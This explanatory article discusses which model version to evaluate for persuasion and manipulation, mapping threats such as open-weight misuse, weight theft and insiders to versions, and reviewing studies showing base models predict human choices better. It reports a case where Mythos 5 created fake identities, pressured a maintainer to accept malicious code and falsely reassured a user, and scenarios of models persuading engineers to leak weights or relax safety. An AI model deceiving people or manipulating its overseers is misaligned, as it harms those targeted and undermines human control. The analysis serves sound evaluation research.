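# Which version of a model to test for persuasion and manipulation

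## Model versions and what persuasion tests measure

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Before releasing a new model, the larger AI companies test it for abilities that could do serious harm, including the ability to change what people believe or do. Someone with bad intentions could use that ability to sway voters or persuade savers to hand over their money. Testers first have to choose which version of the model to test, because a developer has many related versions, some from different points in training and others trained differently, and these can give opposite results.

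A case from September 2026 shows how much results can differ between versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the testing report the AI company published with the model, describes a test in which the model had to run influence campaigns on a simulated social network. A version with reduced training to refuse harmful requests reached median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part. Someone who saw only the refusal could conclude that the model was harmless. The high scores could also mislead, because the campaigns targeted simulated users and nobody knows how real people would have responded.

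### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. It minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the text. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. If 70 of every 100 people who write a certain sentence end it with "yes" and 30 with "no", the best prediction is 0.7 for "yes". A model that gave "yes" 0.99 would have a much higher average, because it would give too little probability to the 30 "no" endings. Pretraining therefore trains the model to match the statistics of what people write, including their mistakes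 and prejudices.

This stage produces the base model. It has had no training to refuse anything, but it is awkward to test because instead of answering a question, it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on examples of requests paired with good replies. The loss function can stay the same as in pretraining, but the data is different. After instruction tuning, an evaluator can ask the model for a letter to an undecided voter and expect to get one.

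The next stage is training on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring replies. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then shifts the language model towards replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This replaces the goal of pretraining, so training no longer favours the 70–30 split in the example above. If the raters prefer "yes", training can push the probability of "yes" close to 1.

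Reasoning training also uses reinforcement learning, but mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. The model learns to reason at length in writing before it replies, and it gets better at planning and at recovering from errors. A single persuasive message may need little of this, but a campaign that runs for weeks across several platforms while its accounts get banned needs a lot of it.

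Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, again through examples and rewards. It is meant to leave the model's skills unchanged, but the method doesn't guarantee that. The released version is the set of weights that the developer deploys after this training.

In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages, and they often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. This makes it harder to test the model without its refusals.

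### Checkpoints, side branches and safeguards

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, any of which can be tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes that model's system card, where Anthropic describes checking for refusals and deliberate underperformance in its dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one.

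A helpful-only version is a post-trained model that follows instructions but has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a developer that trains for several goals together may have no checkpoint from just before safety training to use as the helpful-only version. The developer then has to build one separately, as a side branch that it never releases.

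Bowen and colleagues say that a "pre-mitigation model" should refuse nothing and, in uncontroversial areas where refusals play no part, should be at least as capable as the model after mitigation. The second condition matters because a pre-mitigation model that does worse than the released version at ordinary tasks may get a low persuasion score only because it was poorly made.

Companies use the term "helpful-only" loosely. Anthropic describes the helpful-only version in one place as having no safeguards, and in another, where it reports the influence campaigns, as a variant with *reduced* harmlessness training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 also refers to reduced safety training. The difference matters because a version that still tends to refuse some requests may underperform on the tasks in the test.

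The released version also differs from the deployed system, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before each conversation), filters and monitoring. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is offered to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer pair.

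Removing the outer safeguards does not produce a helpful-only version, because the model's weights also cause it to refuse requests. With no additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 still refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Anthropic's test of coding agents. The outer safeguards still matter. On single requests that touched on eating disorders and carried some risk, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 95.69% of the time without a system prompt and 99.43% of the time on Anthropic's own chat site. Some of Fable 5.1's filters also pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead, so a test of the deployed system can partly be a test of a different model.

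### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and classifies it by how it works. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and offers facts and reasons, so it succeeds only if the case stands up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion, which takes options away by force, and nudging, which changes how options are laid out, are distinct from all of these.

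A chatbot that promotes a pension fund is using rational persuasion if it compares the fund's fees with those of its rivals. It is manipulating the customer if it dwells on their fear of becoming a burden to their children until the customer stops comparing fees, even if every sentence is true. If it makes up last year's returns, it is deceiving the customer.

The main disagreement is over whether manipulation has to cause harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider bypassing someone's reason a harm in itself, which they call process harm, and it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only when the person changes a belief or an action against their own interests. As Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot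 that frightened a smoker into quitting by playing on a phobia would be manipulative under Akbulut and colleagues' definition but probably fall outside the Act's prohibition. Anthropic's higher threshold for harmful manipulation adds another element, the long-term manipulation of beliefs without the target's awareness.

There are good reasons to include the process in testing before release. Researchers can observe the model's behaviour at that stage but not harm to its future users, and they cannot ethically do serious harm to volunteers in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues add that if manipulative behaviour reliably predicted changed minds, evaluators could count the behaviour and skip much of the expensive work with human participants. Their results give this little support, since how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

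If someone's attitude shifts after a long conversation with a model, that is evidence of persuasion, but testers have to examine what the model wrote to tell whether it was manipulation. The person may have responded to a sound argument in one message or to a trick in the next. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative."

### Capability, propensity and effect on people

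Capability is what a model can do when made to try. If an evaluator tells a helpful-only version to write a message that plays on a voter's fear of crime, and the message is skilful, that is evidence of capability. Elicitation is using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do.

Propensity is how often a model does something in given conditions, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to promote a savings account, without mentioning tricks, and the chatbot invents a closing date for the offer in 12 of 100 conversations. Its propensity for that trick under those instructions is 12%. Under other instructions it might be 0% or 60%, so a propensity means very little without its conditions.

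A model's persuasive effect is the change it causes in the people who talk with it. If support for a policy rises by 8 percentage points among those people and by 2 points in a control group, the effect is 6 points.

A refusal is evidence of a model's propensity. The released version of Mythos 5.1 had a propensity of about zero to run the campaigns when asked in that way, so its capability was unknown until Anthropic tested the helpful-only version. Neither test measured what effect the campaigns would have.

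Akbulut and colleagues designed nine studies around these distinctions, with 10,101 participants across Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief about a public policy, finance or health question on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Afterwards everyone gave their final view and faced choices with something at stake, including one about money. The model had a covert goal in both chat conditions. In one, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, which brings the test closer to measuring capability. In the other, they gave no such instructions and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. This brings the test closer to measuring propensity, although the model was still prompted to pursue a covert goal.

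The control group in this study read cards that were also slanted in favour of one option. The measured effect is therefore what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and a comparison with people who read nothing could give a different figure.

### Four kinds of test and three candidate versions

Evaluators have four main ways to study all this:

- In a prediction test, the model gives probabilities for what people will choose in some situation, and the evaluator compares them with the choices that people really made.
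- In a conversation study, people talk with the model about an issue, and the evaluator compares the change in their attitudes with the change in a control group.
- In an attempt count, the evaluator gives the model an opportunity or an instruction to persuade or manipulate and records how often it tries.
- In a simulated campaign, the model works as an agent, with accounts and posting tools on an imitation social network, and a grader scores how well it carries out the operation.

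Some versions are unsuitable for some tests. A base model can supply probabilities directly but is hard to keep in a conversation. A version that refuses will score near zero on a test that asks it to run a campaign, however skilled it is.

Evaluators have good reasons to test any of three versions. The released version is the one people will talk to, with whatever persuasive skill post-training has given it. The helpful-only version is closest to what an attacker would have after getting past the refusals by prompting, further training or stealing the weights. The base model may have knowledge of people that the other two no longer show, since base models tend to predict human choices better than the post-trained models made from them.

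## Starting from the threat and who has access to which version

People can misuse only the versions of a model that they can access. A scammer with an ordinary account can use the deployed system, with its filters and refusals, while someone with a copy of the weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Evaluators can therefore work out which version to test by identifying who poses the threat and what they can access. The base model matters directly in only a few cases.

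### Users of the app or the API

Most people use a model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. Both give access to the deployed system, so testing that version shows what someone can get by asking. For persuasion, that may be a lot, because a local candidate and a foreign influence operation might send the same request for a friendly letter to an undecided voter, and no filter could tell them apart from the text alone.

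Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations and scams. The misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of distillation (training another model on Claude's output), involved the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it can't report what it failed to detect, so the cases don't show how common such misuse is. But a company that tested only its strongest model for persuasion would not have tested the models used in these influence operations and scams.

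Checks on who opens an account only partly limit access. In one of the hacking cases, criminals stole a victim's API key, the credential that software needs to send requests, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Determined users can also get past refusals. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. The evaluator should test the deployed system with repeated attempts, and test the helpful-only version to estimate the most a persistent user could get. The difference between the two results measures how much the safeguards hold back.

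### Customers of fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Some developers sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API without getting access to its weights.

Customers can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the provider's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than $0.20. That model is out of date, and a provider can screen the training data or restrict the training, so the price may be very different today. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which even harmless training data had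 this effect.

A customer who wants persuasive text may find that the released version already agrees to write it, so there are no refusals to remove. But a company that sells fundraising software could fine-tune the model on its most successful appeals, and the result might be much more persuasive than the released version, even if none of the training examples looked dangerous. The evaluator should therefore fine-tune the released version through the provider's service, with the provider's checks switched on, and try both training to remove refusals and training on successful persuasion.

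Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* leaves a gap. It lists the models that Anthropic or its customers had fine-tuned, the strongest of which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic presumed that these models were about as capable as the ones they started from, and it had not evaluated their alignment, meaning whether they might pursue dangerous goals of their own. The fine-tuned models had little usage. Still, the presumption about capabilities is risky for persuasion, because a customer can fine-tune a model specifically to persuade.

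The same inventory includes Claude Gov, which Anthropic trains for national security work and which refuses fewer requests in that area. Its users need at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic did not monitor how they used it. A company can release several versions that refuse different requests, so a test of the public version doesn't cover the others.

### People who download open weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can neither see what they do nor stop them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then trivially disable an external filter, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards inside any model. Developers can only make this more work. Many attackers can skip that work, because other people have already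 shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

The published costs of removing safety training are low but come from older models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. The biggest open models of 2026 are harder to run and fine-tune. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that doing so takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But one such actor can pass the altered model on to everyone else.

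Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so their framework is partly a developer's own view of the problem. It sets "red lines", outcomes that a developer must not allow, in several areas, including large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to act at lower levels of capability than developers of closed ones, because few safeguards remain after release to limit the harm from a mistake. They add that users can remove the hidden markers that identify text as AI-generated, which makes a persuasion campaign harder to trace.

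A mistake in an open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Testing the deployed system is of little use for this threat. The evaluator needs to test the released version after fine-tuning it to remove its refusals and make it more persuasive.

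Some developers publish the base model as well. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as both a base model and a post-trained one, whereas OpenAI released gpt-oss a month later only in post-trained form. Developers decide this separately for each model, so an evaluator has to check which files a release contains. If the base weights are included, an attacker could draw directly on the base model's knowledge of people to predict how a group of voters would react, and use the post-trained model to write the messages.

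### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses unsafe requests. Those reports describe only the version the developer released, which a determined attacker will change.

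The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, starting from a nearly final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b. They first used reinforcement learning to remove its refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests held up. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

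The released version scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above 20%, the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts.

The result in cybersecurity was very different. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Further training raised its scores on the professional-level puzzles by no more than the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too soon.

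OpenAI's study did not cover persuasion. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangers it tests for, tracked biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the study covered the first two. The contrast between those two is still useful for thinking about persuasion. A request to run a covert influence campaign may be like the biology questions, where refusals hid an ability the model already had. A request for an ordinary political message may be more like the hacking tasks, because the released version already complies and only training the model in persuasion could add much to its ability.

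The study also doesn't show how useful it is to test the base model, because the researchers did not start from it. They acknowledge that more pretraining might have produced further gains, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning. The same could be true of persuasion if knowing how people react makes a model more persuasive.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with models attackers could already use. For closed models, it used a helpful-only version of its o3 model as an upper estimate of what someone could get by evading o3's refusals or splitting a harmful task into harmless pieces. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly every test. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed existing open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model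 had not reached the "High" capability level in either area, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

### Thieves of model weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads open weights can, but with a stronger model. How much they can learn from the base model depends on which files they stole.

Test results from the base model apply directly to theft only if the thief takes the base weights. A developer has to copy the released weights to every data centre that serves its users but can keep the base model in far fewer places, so a thief may get only the released weights. Fine-tuning does not turn these back into the base model. Suppose post-training has pushed a correct prediction that 70% of voters will say "yes" up to 99%. A thief with only the released weights has the version that predicts 99%. If further training of those weights can recover the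 70% prediction, the base model's score is a fair guide to what the thief could achieve. Otherwise, the score overstates the danger.

In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA, a family of base models that the company had offered only to approved researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Someone with access had leaked them, which made them just as available as a break-in would have.

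Developers say fairly little about how well they protect their weights. Anthropic is more open than most, and its February report describes ten controls, including a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights and network limits that slow any attempt to copy several terabytes of data out of the company. The controls are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excludes from their scope state programmes that single it out, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. According to a blog post on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic believes no frontier developer is yet secure against such attackers.

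Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* interprets the company's promise to protect against corporate espionage as covering teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all offer Claude through their own clouds.

These exclusions matter for persuasion because states run influence operations. An evaluator concerned about a hostile government should assume that the government could obtain the weights. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as developers close off easier ways to get a model's abilities, such as distillation.

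Unlike stealing the released weights or the base model, distillation gives an attacker a model of its own that imitates the deployed system's replies, including any persuasive skill they contain. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic tests its defences against distillation by fine-tuning base models on Claude's transcripts and measuring how much they improve at coding, hacking and biology. It doesn't measure persuasion in these tests.

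### Staff, contractors and partners before release

People inside a company use models before the public does, and some of those models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it had no plans to release externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. A company that tests for persuasion only before a release will never test the models it keeps internal.

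Early access also extends well beyond employees. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's outside vendors used its models without the filters against biological weapons, because a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clear misuse. Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them about two weeks of access to several models, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. They did not get any model weights.

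The two incidents show that people can reach an unreleased model, or a released one without its usual filters, through arrangements that a company has not considered a risk. Neither incident involved persuasion. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners who run pre-release models without cybersecurity safeguards.

For this threat, the evaluator should list every version that staff, contractors and partners can use, and test the most capable of them with the safeguards those people face. The list may include helpful-only versions and the base model, which researchers need for their work. Anyone outside this group would have to steal a closed base model to use it.

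### The model itself

A model could also manipulate people without anyone asking it to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with the usual safeguards off and access to the live internet. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes how the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It created one false identity to submit the code with a harmless-sounding explanation and another to endorse it. It then emailed the project's maintainer, pressing them to approve the code, and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. People noticed, and the attempt failed.

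The Institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Ten in 122 doesn't measure Mythos 5's propensity for persuasion, because the runs include other models and not every action was an attempt to persuade someone.

Levy and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that persuade the people who are supposed to control them. One of their five scenarios has a chief executive relaxing safety standards under pressure. In another, a model talks a security engineer into leaking its weights, which would get around many of the defences described above. They estimate the risk of such a scenario as

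risk = hazard frequency × p(harm) × impact of harm

A hazard here is a decision that could weaken human control, such as whether to approve a change to a monitoring system. The probability of harm depends on whether the person discusses the decision with the model, whether the model tries to persuade them, and whether they give in. As an invented example, suppose people discuss half of these decisions with the model, it tries to manipulate them in 2% of those discussions, and 30% of the attempts succeed. The probability of harm is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000 decisions.

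The second of those probabilities is a propensity, and evaluators can't measure it with a helpful-only version. That version might attempt manipulation every time it is told to, and using 100% in the calculation instead of 2% would make the risk look fifty times larger. Asking the released version to manipulate someone and recording a refusal isn't enough either, since nobody gave Mythos 5 such an instruction. The evaluator has to observe the version people use, in realistic tasks where manipulation would help it succeed. The helpful-only version is still useful for estimating how well an attempt would work.

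Levy and colleagues also asked eight researchers to judge the scenarios. Most rated four of the five as realistic or very realistic, but they disagreed widely over which was the most dangerous. Eight people are too few to settle the matter. Their disagreement came largely from different views of how well AI persuasion works in such settings, and experiments could test this.

### What a new model adds to those already available

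Someone planning an influence campaign may not need a frontier model. Researchers have fine-tuned very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. If so, stealing the weights of the newest Claude or GPT wouldn't help them much, and a high persuasion score for a new model wouldn't be a reason to withhold it.

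A persuasion score on its own doesn't show how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do. The evaluator has to compare the new model with the best one attackers can already get, and treat both the same way. Suppose a new model shifts attitudes by 12 percentage points after fine-tuning for persuasion, while an existing open model shifts them by 8 points as downloaded and by 11 after the same fine-tuning. The new model adds 1 point, but an evaluator who fine-tuned only the new model would report that it adds 4. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated the worst those models could do.

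The choice of measure affects the comparison too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives results for six models that tried to reverse a listener's attitude. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, succeeded only slightly more often than GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.AI (98.8% versus 97.1%), but its average shift in opinion was about 31% larger (5.21 versus 3.97). When nearly every attempt counts as a success, the success rate can't distinguish good persuaders from better ones. That report's definition of persuasion also includes changing the opinions of other models, so these figures may not apply to people.

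The objection has limits. The Oxford result concerns conversations about politics, and a small model that argues well may still be unable to run dozens of accounts for weeks. The comparison also goes out of date. Casper and colleagues put open models 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, so a stolen model might give its thief an advantage for less than a year, while an open release immediately improves what everyone can get. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on added risk alone, because small increases add up. If each new open model is only 1 point more persuasive than the last, ten releases add 10 points without any single release looking dangerous.

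The objection also fails completely for a model that manipulates the people it works with. The existence of persuasive open models elsewhere doesn't protect an engineer at an AI company from the model they use at work. In this case, the useful comparison is with the model the engineer used before.

### Matching the version to the threat

| Threat | Access | Version to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
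| A user runs a scam or influence campaign | App or API | Deployed system, plus the helpful-only version as an upper estimate | The user faces every safeguard but may get past some of them |
| A customer trains a model to persuade | Fine-tuning service | Released version after fine-tuning through the service | Training can weaken refusals or increase persuasive skill |
| Someone misuses a downloaded model | Open weights | Released version after fine-tuning to comply and to persuade, plus the base model if the developer publishes it | The user can remove all safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model |
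| A criminal group or state steals a model | Whichever weights it took | Helpful-only version and a fine-tuned released version; the base model if the thief could take it or recover its predictions | Released weights do not include the base model |
| Staff, contractors or partners misuse a model | Unreleased models and versions with fewer safeguards | The most capable version they can use, with the safeguards they actually face | Tests tied to public release can miss these versions |
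| The model manipulates people it works with | Conversations and tools at work | The version those people use, in realistic tasks, plus the helpful-only version to measure skill | The risk depends on how often it tries as well as how well it succeeds |

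## Evidence that post-training hides what a model knows about people

Two large studies published in 2026 provide the strongest evidence that base models predict people better than post-trained ones. In some situations, though, post-trained models predict better, and neither study settles whether post-training only hides what the base model knew about people or destroys part of it. The difference matters to anyone who has the released weights but not the base model.

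### Predicting choices in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each pair a base model and a post-trained model from the same organisation. The largest model had 72 billion weights. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in four kinds of game.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can walk away and deal with someone else. The matrix games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but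 disagree about which.

The persuasion game is the most relevant of the four. A seller and a buyer play 20 rounds. In each round, the seller learns whether a product is good or bad and sends the buyer a message, and the buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price. The seller earns money from every sale, so it has a reason to praise bad products too. The buyer would have no reason to believe the message if they played only once, but over 20 rounds it can compare the seller's earlier messages with the products' actual quality, so the seller's reputation matters.

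The buyer was always a person who didn't know that the seller was a language model. Predicting the buyer therefore means predicting when someone will believe an AI's sales talk. The predicting model doesn't have to persuade anyone, so it may predict well without being good at persuasion.

The researchers gave each model the rules, everything that had happened up to the decision, and an unfinished answer. They then read the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next tokens, rather than asking it to write out a prediction. If a model assigns 0.54 to "yes", 0.36 to "no" and 0.10 to everything else, its predicted chance of a purchase is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 60%.

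They then calculated the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won. They excluded a pair of models from a game if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers, or if both correlations were below 0.3.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
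| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The prompt's format does not explain this. Base models still won by about 5 to 1 when both models in a pair received plain text, and by slightly more when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had been trained on. In bargaining and negotiation, Shapira and colleagues also tried ten prompt wordings, including instructions to predict what a participant had decided or to act as a selfish or emotional player. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

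### How firm the persuasion result is

The 32 to 4 result in the persuasion game depends on a single wording of the prompt, because none of the reworded prompts produced a valid pair. It also depends on the filters, which only 36 of the 120 pairs passed. Without the rule about correlations, the score is 35 to 17, because the 16 pairs that the rule removed went 13 to 3 in favour of the post-trained model. It is fair to leave those pairs out, since neither model in them predicted people well, but doing so raises the lead from about 2 to 1 to 8 to 1. Under two looser combinations of the filters, the scores were 40 to 28 and 39 to 28, which could be chance.

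The number of wins also doesn't measure the size of the difference. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the correlation in bargaining fell from 0.33 in the base model to −0.04 in the post-trained one, so the post-trained model could not usefully predict which offers people would accept. In the persuasion game, the correlation fell only from 0.33 to 0.24. Even the base model's correlation of 0.33 accounts for just 11% of the variation in what buyers did.

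The comparisons aren't independent either. Of the 120 pairs, 32 come from the Qwen family, and some base models share a post-trained partner. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the paper's tiny p-values suggest, although base models did do better across many families.

One pattern in the persuasion game does support the researchers' explanation. Base models had their biggest advantage where the buyer had to judge whether the seller was lying. They won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the product's quality, but only 32 to 14 when the seller knew as little as the buyer.

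### Where post-trained models predict better

In the first round, before the players had any history, post-trained models beat base models 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models led 31 to 8 in persuasion.

Shapira and colleagues found the same reversal in two other datasets. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 against an 80% chance of $7.

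Their explanation is that post-training moves a model from describing what people do towards describing what they *should* do. In a simple one-off choice, the two are often close. Across the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than base models' predictions were. Once players have a history, they take revenge, return favours and hold grudges, so the equilibrium predicts their choices less well.

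The one-shot result calls for some caution. The paper's appendix lists every model's correlation with human choices on these games, and none is above 0.16, which is hard to reconcile with the report that 71 pairs passed a filter of 0.3. The lottery result doesn't have this problem, since many models reached correlations of 0.6 or more on the lotteries.

If the pattern holds outside games, the base model's advantage would matter little for a single message to a stranger, which resembles the first round of a game. It would matter more in a romance scam or a long political conversation, where the target reacts to earlier messages.

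Other limits apply to all four games. People chose between only two or three options, and they played against language models, which may behave differently from human opponents. Players in the matrix games knew that their opponent might be artificial. All the models tested were open-weight, because outsiders can't get the base versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. The base advantage grew with model size, though, so there is no sign that it disappears in larger models. In bargaining, it rose from 0.22 points of correlation for models under 3 billion weights to 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more.

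### A wider test on psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much wider range of behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. The tasks included learning which slot machine paid best, judging moral dilemmas, spotting phishing emails and deciding whether "bunkpunk" was an English word.

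The researchers scored each response by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did. Pretraining minimises the same quantity, and a lower score means a better prediction. They compared models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their base models and expressed the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores.

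Every type of post-training made the predictions worse. The average decline was d = 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to handle images. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

These effects are small, since by a common rule of thumb even d = 0.2 counts as small. With d = 0.1, a randomly drawn score from the base model would be better than one from the post-trained model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were equally good. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a loss of d = 0.1 means that the post-trained model typically gives people's real responses about a tenth less probability, for example 45% instead of 50%, which nobody choosing a single message for a single voter would notice.

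However, the gap has grown in the Qwen family, where the loss from instruction tuning was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models got better at predicting people. This is only one family, but it suggests that results from older models may understate the gap in newer ones.

The loss also varies by subject. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the average loss was largest in experiments on language, at 0.18, and smallest in economic games, at 0.06. The small loss in games may still be compatible with the lopsided results of Shapira and colleagues, because a small difference can produce many wins if it is consistent. The two studies also share some data. Psych-201 includes both the repeated matrix games, where base models did better, and the one-shot games, where post-trained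 models did better, so averaging over them may cancel out part of the effect.

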